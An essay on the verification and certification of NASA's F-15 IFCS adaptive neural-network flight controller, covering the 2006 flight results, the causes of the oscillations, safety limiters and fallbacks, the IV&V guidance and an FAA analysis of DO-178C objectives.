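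A locked stabilator also changes the loads on the structure, because other surfaces have to make up for it. With the left stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, the right one moved 3 more degrees and the ailerons moved more than 5 degrees each. For the 2006 flights, the team chose only manoeuvres whose predicted loads were within 70% of the design limit. Most loads were below that, but a few on the ailerons were as high as 84%. High loads are less serious on an aileron, whose actuator gives way before the structure fails, than on a stabilator, which can be damaged if pushed to its limit.

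The team had hoped to run the loads model on the aircraft as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory. Engineers also had to adjust the model after flights, so an onboard version would have needed repeated software changes and retesting. Burken and Larson nevertheless list an onboard loads monitor. Larson and colleagues describe the model only as part of the simulation, so it is unclear whether the monitor ever flew.

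Engaging the network with a failure selected took up to 14 switch and button actions. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards. Its displays showed every network weight and marked any exceeded limit in red. Engineers could stop a test when something looked wrong, but they would have been too slow to respond to a hardover.

### The 2006 flights

The flight tests began in early 2006. Two pilots compared the healthy aircraft, the aircraft with a simulated failure, and the aircraft with the failure while the network was learning. They flew at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, holding formation with an F-18 and keeping a gunsight on one in a 3 g turn.

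The simulated failures were an altered canard response, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch, and a locked left stabilator. Congress set a milestone of completing a flight demonstration, and the project team aimed to improve flying qualities by one level after a failure.

Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. They also rated the tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation on a scale where 1 means none. The table gives the ratings for fine tracking in formation. Where a pilot rated pitch and sideways control separately, the table shows both.

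| Failure | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard factor −0.5 | A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Canard factor −0.5 | B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stabilator locked at trim | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Stabilator locked at trim | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 sideways | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 sideways |
| Stabilator 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
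| Stabilator 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 sideways | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 sideways |
| Stabilator 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stabilator 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 sideways | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 sideways |

The network helped with the canard failure, and for pilot B it improved fine tracking from Level 2 to Level 1. But the failure was less severe than the simulator had predicted, so there was little to improve. In the 3 g turn, pilot B found sideways control slightly worse with the network on.

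Results with the locked stabilator were mixed. When the surface was locked 2 degrees from trim, pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish with the network on. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that the network had reduced the unwanted roll by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. Pilot B rated lateral handling Level 3 with the same failure and the network on. In the 3 g turn, his ratings for fine tracking worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 laterally.

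The ratings are few and come from two pilots, who were also learning as they flew. The first time pilot A flew with the stabilator locked at trim, without the network, he gave ratings of 6 and 5. On a later flight he rated the same failure 3 and 3. Practice had improved his ratings as much as the network improved either pilot's ratings on any stabilator failure. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who haven't practised on the smaller failures.

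Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that with the stabilator locked at trim, the average fine-tracking rating in formation worsened from 4 without the network (individual ratings of 5, 3 and 4) to 5 with it (ratings of 3 and 7). They note that a definitive rating would need more data.

### What caused the oscillations

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced pilot B's sideways oscillation to two weights. One fed roll commands into the pitch axis, which reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. The other, in the roll network, could have corrected the distortion. In the case they analysed, it stayed at −0.15, while their linear model showed that −0.5 would have restored a normal response. It didn't grow because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors were inside the dead zone, which was meant to stop the network from learning too much.

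Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a more basic problem with the inputs. One input included the compensator's output, which the software calculates from the same error as the learning signal $Z$. If $B_a$ is roughly $cZ$ for some positive number $c$, then

$$Z B_a\approx cZ^2$$

This is never negative, so the weight moves in the same direction whether the error is positive or negative. The delay between the computers caused some error whenever the pilot moved the stick, so the weight kept growing. Eventually the gain was high enough to cause oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

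The weights also grew on flights with larger canard failures. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the pitch loop's stability margins from the pilots' stick movements. The gain margin here is how far the loop gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard factor | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
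|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | Not yet flown | 12.4° | Not yet flown |

This is the strongest evidence from the flights that the network helped. At a factor of −1.5, the gain could fall by 44% with the network but only 18% without it. But the calculation holds the weights at their average values after a series of training manoeuvres, so it doesn't give the margins in the first seconds after the failure.

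The weights also did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, one weight reached its limit and the loop gain kept rising. The higher gain improved the match with the reference model but left less margin for further increases, and Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually excite the aircraft's structure. The controller did not measure its own stability margin, so it could not stop raising the gain when that margin became too small.

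The Gen 2a redesign removed the compensator's output from the neural network's inputs. It also gave each axis a single dead zone, changed the yaw controller and the learning rates, and added a term that makes the weights decay. According to Burken, Hanson and colleagues, it performed significantly better in flights with control surface failures than both the earlier network and the controller without a neural network.

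### How often the limiter tripped

Bomben and colleagues report that the limiter caused no nuisance trips during normal flying in 2006 but disengaged the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, attributes every safety disengagement up to then to very aggressive pilot inputs. Burken and Larson counted 14 trips caused by the limiter by April 2009. They do not give the number of hours or engagements, so the trip rate is unknown.

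These trips show that the limiter and the reversion logic worked in flight, but the evidence that the limiter would catch a real hardover comes from simulation. Pilots are also likely to fly aggressively in an emergency, when an unnecessary reversion would do the most harm.

### When a safe fallback can replace proof about the network

The case for this design is that engineers don't need to know what the network will learn. If the limiter contains every bad command and the conventional control law can always take over, a faulty network is only a nuisance. Both protections have fixed logic, so engineers can test them against requirements and don't have to test the learned state space. For a research aircraft, this was a sensible way to fly software that nobody could fully verify, but it depends on both of those conditions holding.

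The commands the limiter lets through must be safe at every flight condition. The team designed the limiter for hardovers, but the problem pilots met was oscillation. Altitude also provided much of the safety. A downward change of 1 g lasting one second makes an aircraft lose about 16 feet and leaves it descending at 32 feet per second, which is unimportant at 15,000 feet but could be fatal just before landing. The project also dropped its planned supersonic flights because of design difficulties and limited resources, so the evidence covers only part of the F-15's flight envelope.

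The limiter also depended on knowing the failure. Its designers used the simulator to tune the window's speed for each type and size of simulated failure. The aircraft could use the right setting because its own computers had created the failure. With real damage, something would have to identify the failure first, although the network's main attraction was that it didn't need this information. A single setting permissive enough for every kind of damage would give a faulty network more freedom on a healthy aircraft.

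The second condition is that the conventional control law can fly the aircraft after reversion. The F-15 flights hardly tested this. Bomben and colleagues describe reversion as a transition to the baseline aircraft, which suggests that it also removed the simulated failure, whereas real damage would remain. The ratings with the network off don't test this condition either, because the pilots were still using the research control law.

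The team did not fly larger stabilator failures because reverting would have caused excessive transients. In simulation, the largest failures also sometimes tripped the limiter within a few cycles of engagement, so reversion was most likely in the cases where it was hardest to make safe. This happened with scripted stick movements but not with recorded pilot inputs, so the trips depend partly on how the pilot reacts.

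How much proof the fallback can replace depends on whether the conventional law can land the damaged aircraft. If it can, the network improves handling but is not essential, so engineers can rely on reversion in place of some direct evidence about the network. If it can't, reverting may lose the aircraft, so engineers need direct evidence that the network will keep it flying. A limited network is easiest to justify in the intermediate case, where the conventional law can land the aircraft but handles it badly.

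A less drastic fallback would freeze the weights and keep the research control law. The limiter already stopped learning when a command reached the edge of its window, but frozen weights are useful only if they were good when learning stopped. The Ames confidence tool might have helped judge whether they were good if anyone had established what level of confidence was enough.

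## The NASA IV&amp;V Facility's guidance for practitioners, 2005 to 2007

The F-15 team chose its limits and fallbacks with detailed knowledge of the aircraft, the network and the simulated failures. An outside reviewer starts without that knowledge and needs to know what to ask for. NASA has such reviewers at its Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, which checks mission software separately from the teams that develop it. The facility became more prominent in July 2000, when NASA transferred it from Ames to the Goddard Space Flight Center, which develops flight hardware and software.

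An entry in NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) called for peer-reviewed research on how to independently check software such as neural networks and expert systems. The Facility paid the Institute for Scientific Research (ISR), the Fairmont contractor that put the networks into the F-15's control laws, to study the problem and write a general guide.

### From a survey to a guide

The ISR researchers first published a survey, *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003), in which they noted that testing a network on data similar to its training data was one of the few checks available. A later literature review, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), lists the survey's five groups of methods: automated testing, runtime monitoring, formal methods, cross-validation and visualization. Cross-validation means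 training a network several times and holding back a different part of the data for testing each time.

Three publications came out of the contract. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005) collected the more promising techniques in ten chapters, including risk and hazard analysis. It appeared in November 2005 with a 2006 copyright date, and its publisher announced that a comprehensive guide would follow. ISR also issued a technical report in 2005, *Guidance for the Independent Verification and Validation of Neural Networks*. *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), a 133-page book, followed with the same lead authors as the report.

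The book's title dropped the word "Independent". Martha Wetherholt, NASA's manager for software assurance and safety, recommended the book to developers and assurance staff as well as to people who verify and validate software.

Taylor had worked on the development and flight qualification of the F-15 system, which gave the team experience that few outside reviewers had. But the team's published F-15 example was not an independent review, because ISR researchers compared the network with two requirements and interface documents that ISR itself had written. IEEE Standard 1012, on which the guide builds, describes independence as having separate technical staff, management and budget.

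### What the standard supplies and what a network adds

IEEE 1012 is a general standard for software verification and validation. It lists the reviewer's tasks for each stage of a system's life, along with the documents each task needs and the reports it produces. The list grows with the software's integrity level, which ranges from 1 to 4 and reflects how serious a failure would be. DO-178B is instead organised around the results that the applicant must show.

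Pullum and colleagues wrote the guide as a supplement to the standard's 1998 edition. They first cover the topics that a neural network adds, from hazard analysis and training sets to stability and operational monitors. They then go through the standard's six processes in order: management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance. Dryden and Ames had extended a different life-cycle standard in a similar way in their 2002 guide, which lists Taylor in its acknowledgements.

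The table below lists these topics by stage of development and use. Its entries on networks apply the topics to the two types of F-15 network.

| Stage | Usual task under IEEE 1012 | For a pretrained network | An online-learning network also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Identify hazards and set the integrity level | A reason for using a network, and the effect of a wrong output | The effect of learning the wrong thing, or of learning at the wrong time |
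| Requirements | Check that requirements are correct, complete and testable | Error limits and input ranges | Rules for when, how far and how fast it may learn |
| Design | Trace the design to the requirements | Review of the topology and training method | Review of the learning rule and its stability |
| Implementation | Compare the code with the design | Control of training data and weights | Control of starting weights and learning settings |
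| Test | Run tests against the requirements | Tests between and beyond the training points | Tests from several learned states |
| Operation and maintenance | Assess changes and new conditions of use | Repeated checks after retraining | Continuous monitoring |

The first row shows how much a reviewer's question can matter. A hazard list for the F-15 that contained only hardovers would have justified the floating limiter but omitted the steady growth of a single weight, which caused oscillations in flight. A reviewer who also asked what happens when the network learns too much would have needed evidence about that weight.

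Similarly, a design review could have compared each of the sigma-pi network's inputs with its learning signal. An engineer could have found on paper that the compensator's output and the learning signal depended on the same error.

### Requirements phase: what "smooth" means

A requirement is testable if someone has stated beforehand what result would satisfy it. For a learning network, the reviewer needs requirements for what the network must do, such as how closely its outputs must match reference data, and for how it must learn. The learning requirements cover the data it may learn from, the limits on its weights and whether it should keep what it learned before a failure.

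Darrah and colleagues found that a research project like IFCS often lacks such requirements. Precise ones are hard to elicit, so its engineers work from general goals that they understand but have not written down exactly. Darrah's team suggested using the rules extracted from the Dynamic Cell Structure to check these goals, for example that the derivatives change smoothly between regions of the flight envelope.

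A reviewer can compare the three published rules for pitching moment. The midpoint of the range for the angle-of-attack derivative is about 0.378 in the first cell, 0.442 in the second and 0.340 in the third, and the midpoint Mach numbers are 0.757, 0.782 and 0.801. The derivative therefore rises by 17% and then falls by 23% while the Mach number changes by less than 0.05, though altitude and angle of attack also change a little.

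Judging whether a fall of 23% is smooth enough requires a limit to compare it with. A reviewer would ask for the largest change allowed between neighbouring cells, and for simulation results showing that the controller tolerates a change that large. An acceptable answer would list all neighbouring pairs and show that every change is below the limit.

The check on input ranges is more definite because the requirements give the ranges. Darrah and colleagues point out that Mach number and altitude never reach zero within their permitted ranges, so a rule that includes zero for either deserves further analysis. But sideslip passes through zero in normal flight, so the first published rule's sideslip range of −0.079 to 0.004 degrees is acceptable.

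The rules could also lead a reviewer to questions that the requirements didn't cover, such as whether the derivatives for the stabilator and pitch rate should be exactly zero in all three cells. The reviewer would keep the question open until the developer produced the data for those two outputs.

### Implementation phase: where the weights came from

Reviewers of ordinary software compare the code with the design. A neural network's training data, settings and final weights need the same control as source code. Pullum and colleagues cover the analysis of training sets separately from the configuration management of training and design.

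For the F-15's pretrained network, a reviewer would ask for a record that links each file of weights to its training set, starting weights, algorithm settings and stopping rule. The record would also have to describe the aircraft the data represent. A good test is whether another engineer can use the record to repeat the training and get the same weights, or at least errors within the specified limits.

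The F-15 records would have failed on two points. They did not list the networks restricted to part of the flight envelope, and the modelled engine nozzles did not match the real ones. Comparing the nozzles takes a few minutes and gives a yes-or-no answer.

The comparison works only if somebody thinks to record the nozzles. A reviewer can reduce the risk of such an omission by asking for the complete configuration of the modelled aircraft and comparing it item by item with that of the aircraft that will fly.

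An online-learning network also needs a record of its starting weights, learning gains and dead zones, and a decision on whether it keeps what it learned in flight after landing.

### Operation phase: when every cycle is a change

Under IEEE 1012, when somebody proposes a change to a system in service, reviewers assess it and repeat the verification and validation tasks it affects. This process works well for retraining a pretrained network. But the F-15's sigma-pi network could change its weights in every cycle, so reviewers would have to approve limits in advance and rely on a monitor to keep the network within them.

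A reviewer of a monitor asks what it measures, at what value it acts, what happens then, and how often it will act without cause. The first three answers were clear from the settings of the F-15's floating limiter, and a tester can inject an excessive command to see whether reversion starts on time. The fourth remained unknown because the project published no trip rate.

A reviewer asking the same questions could accept the Dynamic Cell Structure's novelty monitor as an aid to development but not as a safeguard, because it had no agreed threshold.

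Darrah and colleagues point out that a simulated failure may make the network learn outside the expected input ranges, and they would mark such regions for more simulation before the project proceeds. A cell outside the range may therefore be a defect or the learning that NASA wanted. The reviewer could ask for one range for the healthy aircraft and a wider one, supported by simulations, for failures, though this brings back the problem of listing the failures.

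### Process advice and testable criteria

The guide mostly gives process advice. Its recommendations follow the standard's processes, and the standard assigns tasks without setting numerical limits for a particular product. Configuration checks can give a yes or no directly, but tests, stability analysis and monitors give a clear result only after the project has chosen an error limit, a margin or a threshold. Hazard analysis and the choice of network remain matters of judgment.

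In the same year, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) at the University of York argued in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* that evidence of this kind could not be the main evidence. They worked under a US research contract whose reports were to go to NASA. They distinguish process evidence, which shows that developers followed a sound procedure, from product evidence, which shows how the finished system behaves.

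Like Jacklin, they note that meeting Level A for the program that runs a network would not show what the network has learned. They propose that a safety argument for an adaptive system should rest mainly on product evidence, supported by process evidence.

Alexander and colleagues divide an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe regions. In the first two, engineers could run the adaptive controller alongside a conventional one and check that any differences do not significantly affect the flying. In the unsafe region, where the conventional controller fails, they would simulate assumed kinds of damage and show that the adaptive controller can handle them. An F-15 reviewer could quite easily turn the side-by-side comparison into a criterion, such as a maximum difference in the healthy aircraft's pitch response with the network on and off.

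The learning matters in the third region, where the York proposal is no further along than the guide. In a footnote, the York group asks whether NASA has any guidance on defining or validating the assumed damage. The group also left its detailed argument patterns to a later phase of the project.

The two approaches partly overlap. The York group still wanted process arguments for checking the implementation and for showing that developers had looked hard enough for hazards, and a task-based guide helps with both. The York report also describes a proposed fuel gauge whose developers would control training statistically to put an upper limit on the error. Good training practice would then also produce evidence about the product.

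### Later use and criticism

The 2016 FAA study by Wilkinson and colleagues lists both the 2005 technical report and the 2002 Dryden and Ames guide in its references. This shows that certification researchers knew the work, but not that a reviewer had applied the guide to a flying system.

The sharpest criticism is of the categories the ISR researchers started from. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* credits the 2003 survey with the more detailed analysis of networks for flight control, both pretrained and online-learning. But in reviewing studies from 2011 to 2018, it groups methods by their aims, because it found that many traditional techniques are often no longer effective for neural networks. The criticism applies to the guide to the extent that a reviewer relies on the standard's ordinary tasks, and applies less to additions such as training-set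 analysis and operational monitors.

Car makers had a similar problem with their safety standard, ISO 26262. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reported from workshops with Swedish automotive experts that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, since reviewing source code reveals little about hundreds of millions of weights. It recommended transferring knowledge from aerospace and using "safety cages", which keep a network within limits much as the F-15's limiter did.

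The guide's foundation has lasted better than its categories. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) still takes definitions from IEEE 1012. Pullum's article for a systems engineering reference work, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, keeps the general definitions of verification and validation and treats the AI part as one subsystem among others. It adds that this subsystem needs methods beyond the conventional ones. ISO/IEC (2025) has drafted a technical specification for verifying and validating AI systems in general, and has a separate document on the formal assessment of neural networks' robustness.

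## The Honeywell and NASA Langley table of DO-178C objectives

The IV&V Facility's guide follows IEEE 1012, so a reviewer can't use it to find out which DO-178C objectives a learning controller would have trouble meeting. The FAA funded a two-phase study of that question through NASA Langley. In the first phase, Langley staff surveyed learning methods and their uses and collected 206 references. In the second, a Honeywell team that had not worked on the first phase compared one type of learning controller with DO-178C.

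Honeywell published its findings as a NASA contractor report, *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013). In April 2016 the FAA published both phases together as DOT/FAA/TC-16/4, the study by Wilkinson and colleagues cited in earlier sections. The FAA report starts from the difficulties that Jacklin and others at Ames had described, but goes through DO-178C's objectives by number, with reasons and possible remedies.

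### One controller, and the systems left out

Wilkinson and colleagues found learning systems too varied to assess as a group, so they defined a representative flight controller. The controller compares the aircraft's response with a model of the expected response and calculates new values for its parameters on board. Its configuration stays fixed unless a trigger puts those values into use. The trigger can be a pilot's command, a failure, or a signal from a system that monitors the health of sensors, actuators and control surfaces. The F-15's sigma-pi controller was broadly similar, since a pilot engaged it and the software limited its weights.

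The two main safety requirements are that the controller's parameters stay within preset ranges that guarantee stability and that the control error shrinks to within an arbitrarily small distance of zero. The FAA report gives the time allowed as "infinite time", probably a misprint for "in finite time". A tester can check that an error falls below half a degree within three seconds, but no test is long enough to disprove a claim about infinite time. The error requirement is also stricter than what can be proved with the usual Lyapunov argument when the network represents the damage only approximately.

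The team excluded genetic algorithms, which produce solutions by random variation and selection, and programs that rewrite themselves while running, because both seemed extremely hard to model. It also excluded tables of stored gains, because standard DO-178C methods can verify them.

The study also excluded networks that engineers train before flight and then keep fixed. The team did not analyse these networks, so the study has no findings on the F-15's pretrained network. A reader could still infer that ordinary methods are enough for them too, because the sentence excluding them begins with "Similarly" and follows the one on stored gains.

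The Langley phase had some advice on fixed networks. It considered their safety concerns similar to those of any other fixed design, provided that developers could show the following:

- The training data completely and correctly represent the intended behaviour.
- The network performs well on separate verification data.
- Its nonlinear behaviour is safe over the whole range of inputs, including between test points.
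- The learning function is disabled and cannot restart by accident in flight.
- Developers have dealt with the usual concerns for that application.

Langley also noted that people often cannot trace a network's structure to its requirements by inspection and must instead show that the network behaves as specified. This departs further from DO-178C than the comparison with fixed designs suggests. A table for pretrained networks would probably have fewer difficult testing entries, because reference data can supply the expected results, but traceability would still be difficult.

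### Five safety objectives for the whole system

DO-178C assumes that the system requirements given to the software team are correct, so the Honeywell team began with those requirements. The team defined five safety objectives that system engineers should satisfy, mostly before software work starts. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent on the F-15.

| System objective | Proposed techniques | Closest F-15 equivalent |
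|---|---|---|
| Ensure during development that learning is stable and converges | Lyapunov proofs, automated analysis, designs with proven properties such as L1 control | Lyapunov analysis of the design |
| Keep it stable and convergent in flight | Runtime monitors with recovery logic, limits on inputs and learned values, the Ames confidence tool | Weight limits, floating limiter, reversion |
| Let it control the aircraft only when appropriate | Engagement based on health monitoring and confidence tools | Pilot's switches, with control-room clearance |
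| Avoid unsafe transients when it engages or disengages | Fading between control laws, learning before the trigger | One-second fade after an automatic trip |
| Avoid adapting to noise, or drifting when the data contain little information | A dead band on the inputs, Bayesian updates only when the data are informative | Dead zones on the error |

Under the first objective, engineers write down what each proof assumes, such as linear aircraft dynamics, and set limits on flight conditions, learned values and convergence time. They then define a monitor to detect violations and specify how the system should recover. If a proof assumed that an actuator responds within 0.05 seconds, a monitor could compare the actuator's commanded and measured positions. Testers could check the monitor software even if nobody could prove the assumption.

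This approach works less well after damage. Severe damage is likely to violate the assumptions, so the monitors might disengage the learning controller in the emergency it was meant for. Researchers in the Langley phase had raised a related concern about direct adaptive controllers, in which learning sets the control parameters directly. Engineers may be unable to set safe bounds for those parameters or provide a conventional controller to fall back on, so safety might depend entirely on analysis done before the system enters service. The Honeywell objectives assume that both bounds and some form of recovery are available.

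Learning before the trigger has a similar weakness. It avoids having to shake the controls to produce informative data, but if the trigger is a failure, everything learned by then is about the healthy aircraft.

The table of objectives also lacks a step for writing requirements about noise. For the last four objectives, it refers engineers to the development activities listed under the first, which cover engagement, transients and monitors, but not noise or uninformative data. The oscillations on the F-15 showed the need for such a requirement, because one weight had learned too much and another too little. A useful requirement would therefore specify both the noise that the dead zone must reject and the largest error it may ignore.

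### The objective-by-objective verdicts

An appendix to the FAA report lists 49 of DO-178C's 71 objectives. It gives reasons why 39 are harder to meet for the chosen controller, describes eight as no harder or possibly no harder, and has no entry on difficulty for two. The table below groups those 39 objectives.

| Group | Objectives | Why they are harder | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing requirements and source code | 5 | Stability may be lost as engineers break requirements down, and behaviour depends on learning history | Reuse the system engineers' mathematical models as software requirements |
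| Compliance of each level with the one above | 6 | Reviews may miss some of the evolving behaviour | Formal methods that check whether safety properties survive at each level |
| Accuracy and consistency | 4 | Worst-case memory use and timing depend on what the system has learned | Formal methods, with limits and monitors for computer resources |
| Compatibility with the flight computer | 4 | Same as for accuracy and consistency | Verify that the software implements those limits and monitors |
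| Verifiability | 4 | Tests may not be able to cover every learned configuration | Choose testing or another method for each item |
| Traceability | 3 | Links may not show that all intended behaviour is present and nothing else | Formal methods |
| Accuracy of algorithms | 2 | Reviews may not show that stability has survived | Formal methods |
| Requirements-based tests, including abnormal inputs | 4 | Inputs and learned values have too many combinations | Proofs, random simulation, equivalence classes |
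| Correct test procedures | 1 | Expected results are hard to predict | Generate test cases and results with formal methods |
| Test coverage of requirements and data files | 3 | Same as for requirements-based tests | Count analysis and simulation alongside tests |
| Structural coverage | 3 | Covering the code does not cover the learned values | Static analysis and proofs, plus a new measure |

Most entries in the table list the same formal methods as remedies, with no indication of which method suits which objective. The table is more useful for finding difficulties than for planning a project.

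The one-gain controller from the earlier stability analysis illustrates the first row. Two programs implementing its learning rule had very different stability limits because they did two operations in a different order, yet a reviewer could trace both to the same requirement. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend discrete-time models for digital systems, which would reveal the difference before anyone wrote the code.

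The concern about computer resources depends on the type of network. The F-15's sigma-pi network had a fixed number of weights, so its calculations took about the same time whatever it had learned. A Dynamic Cell Structure network can add cells and has to search them for the nearest one. If each comparison took 2 microseconds and the software had a millisecond for the search, it could search at most 500 cells. Limiting the network to 500 cells in the requirements would give testers a definite worst case.

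The conclusions about testing apply even though the chosen controller is deterministic. A tester can load a set of weights and repeat a test exactly, but still has to decide which weights to load and what result to expect.

The Honeywell team marked only one objective, producing the executable program and loading it on the flight computer, as definitely no harder. It marked seven others as possibly no harder. Four of these cover conformance to standards for requirements, design and code. The other three are keeping software partitions separate, checking the output of integration, and explaining differences between actual and expected test results.

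The verdict on test results seems too optimistic, because two correct versions of a learning controller can diverge during a long run. Engineers must then decide whether a mismatch comes from a fault or from rounding, which is easier when the parameters are fixed.

One of the two blank entries concerns how software components exchange data and control, and the other concerns code that the compiler adds. Wilkinson and colleagues say that limited resources left the table incomplete and that they could not decide whether some objectives posed special difficulties.

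The appendix also omits 22 objectives. One concerns the software architecture, and the others cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. The appendix should have analyzed configuration management, because Jacklin's view that learning does not make configuration management harder is doubtful for the network's weights.

### Complete code coverage and a missed fault

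Structural coverage helps find behaviour that the requirements don't specify. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes DO-178C's aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". In a learning controller, unwanted behaviour can come from values in memory even when every line of code has a purpose.

Suppose that a program updates a weight and then limits it to between −0.5 and 0.5:

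1. Add the change to the weight.
2. If the weight is above 0.5, set it to 0.5.
3. If the weight is below −0.5, set it to −0.5.

Three tests, in which the new weight would be 0.6, 0 and −0.6, exercise every line and both outcomes of each decision. Each decision has only one condition, so these tests also meet the strictest coverage requirement for Level A.

However, a fault elsewhere could divide zero by zero and make the change to the weight "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic. Any ordinary comparison with this value is false, so neither limit takes effect. Adding any number to it gives "not a number" again, so the weight never recovers. A proof about real numbers would miss the fault because it would show that the weight always stays within its limits. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, could find the problem if it modelled the computer's arithmetic.

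Wilkinson and colleagues propose using static analysis and proofs to cover every path through the program. They acknowledge that this would not meet the strictest coverage criterion or cover decisions that do not create branches. It would also provide no measure of coverage for the learned values.

### Moving the burden from tests to requirements

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the learned state space is too large for testing alone to justify certification, a difficulty they call "insuperable unless guided by analysis". They recommend first building a safety case, then deriving safety requirements from it through system design, and then applying DO-178C and its supplements. They consider DO-178B inadequate because it lacks the supplements' methods for replacing some tests with analysis.

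The safety requirements should specify when adaptation may start, which learned values are allowed, and what happens when a value leaves its range. Engineers would write these requirements in mathematical notation and include them in computer models. Formal tools could then prove properties of the models, generate tests, and calculate the expected results that Jacklin had found missing. Engineers would still need the tests to check the program on the real computer.

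Limited evidence shows that such proofs are possible. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) formally verified a controller that adapts to follow a reference model. He wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates with unknown constants, then used QEPCAD, a computer algebra program, to solve the resulting formula.

The formula states that there are numbers for which the guarantee holds in every permitted state. For example, the one-state controller has an error $\varepsilon$ that its network cannot represent. If $\varepsilon$ never exceeds 0.02 in size, is there a bound $B$ beyond which the Lyapunov function always falls?

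$$\exists B\;\forall e,\varepsilon:\quad |\varepsilon|\le0.02\ \text{ and }\ |e|>B\ \Rightarrow\ -e^2+e\varepsilon<0$$

The smallest such bound is 0.02. The proof covers every tracking error $e$ beyond it, which no finite set of tests could do. But the time needed to solve such formulas can grow extremely fast with the number of variables, and a real aircraft has many more states and weights. The proof also applies only to aircraft that the equations describe.

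Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the tools needed to show that the compiled program meets its requirements on the flight computer and that it always finishes in time. Few developers had the specialised skills for formal methods.

Their position on tool qualification is less clear. In the main text they see no need to change DO-178C's guidance on qualifying tools, but in the appendix they expect difficulty in qualifying tools that generate adaptive code or simulate all of its behaviour. The guidance may well be adequate, but developers would still have to qualify the kinds of tools that most of the proposed remedies depend on.

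### Two missing techniques

Testers of ordinary software reduce an infinite number of inputs to a manageable set by dividing them into equivalence classes, groups of values that the program should treat alike. They then test a few values from each class and at its boundaries. If a program limits a command to 4 g, for example, 5 g and 6 g belong to the same class. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted similar classes for learned values, preferably only a few. They also wanted a counterpart to structural coverage that would measure how much of the learned state space the verification had covered. Neither technique was known at the time.

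The appendix suggests basing the classes on continuity, because similar weights should produce similar behaviour. A rough calculation for a network like the F-15's pitch network shows the difficulty. Assume that each of its seven inputs stays between −1 and 1 and each weight between −0.5 and 0.5. If no weight in a class differs from the tested value by more than $d$, the output differs by at most $7d$. Keeping that difference below 0.1 requires $d$ to be about 0.014, which divides each weight's range into 35 parts and produces

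$$35^7\approx 64\ \text{billion classes}$$

Running every class for 20 seconds in real time would take about 41,000 years in total. Testing only the limits of the weights takes far fewer runs, but it does not show how the aircraft behaves over time.

Even a good set of classes might not be enough if testers freeze the weights during each test. Suppose that a controller has two errors, $x$ and $y$, and that learning can choose between settings A and B:

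| Setting | New $x$ after one cycle | New $y$ after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5x+2y$ | $0.5y$ |
| B | $0.5x$ | $2x+0.5y$ |

With either setting alone, both errors shrink toward zero. But if the controller starts with $x=1$ and $y=0$ and alternates between the settings, beginning with B, the errors are 4.25 and 1 after two cycles and about 19.1 and 4.5 after four. The learning controller would be unstable even though each frozen setting would pass its tests. Real weights seldom alternate like this, but the example shows why the classes would also have to limit how quickly the weights can change.

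A coverage measure could then be the share of classes that tests visit. But a developer whose tests had visited 1% of the classes would need to know whether any test could reach the other 99%. A similar question arises in ordinary software when no test reaches some lines of code, but engineers can examine those lines one by one.

As of 2026, no certification authority seems to have accepted a form of either technique for learned states. Researchers have found partial substitutes for networks with fixed weights. In the Stanford group's fuel-gauge network, for example, each pattern of on and off neurons defines a group of inputs for which the network is linear. These groups classify inputs rather than learned values, and neuron coverage does not measure learned values either. Some more recent assurance work considers how well data and tests cover a trained model's inputs, which does not help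 with weights that change in flight.

### Does certification need no major change?

Wilkinson and colleagues write that their methods fit the current regulatory framework and that "no major change need be contemplated". The claim is plausible for the regulations themselves. The FAA's rules for large aircraft describe stability as behaviour that engineers can demonstrate. For example, after a disturbance the aircraft must return close to its trimmed speed, and short oscillations must die out quickly. The rules do not mention gain or phase margins, so they do not exclude a controller whose margins change as it learns.

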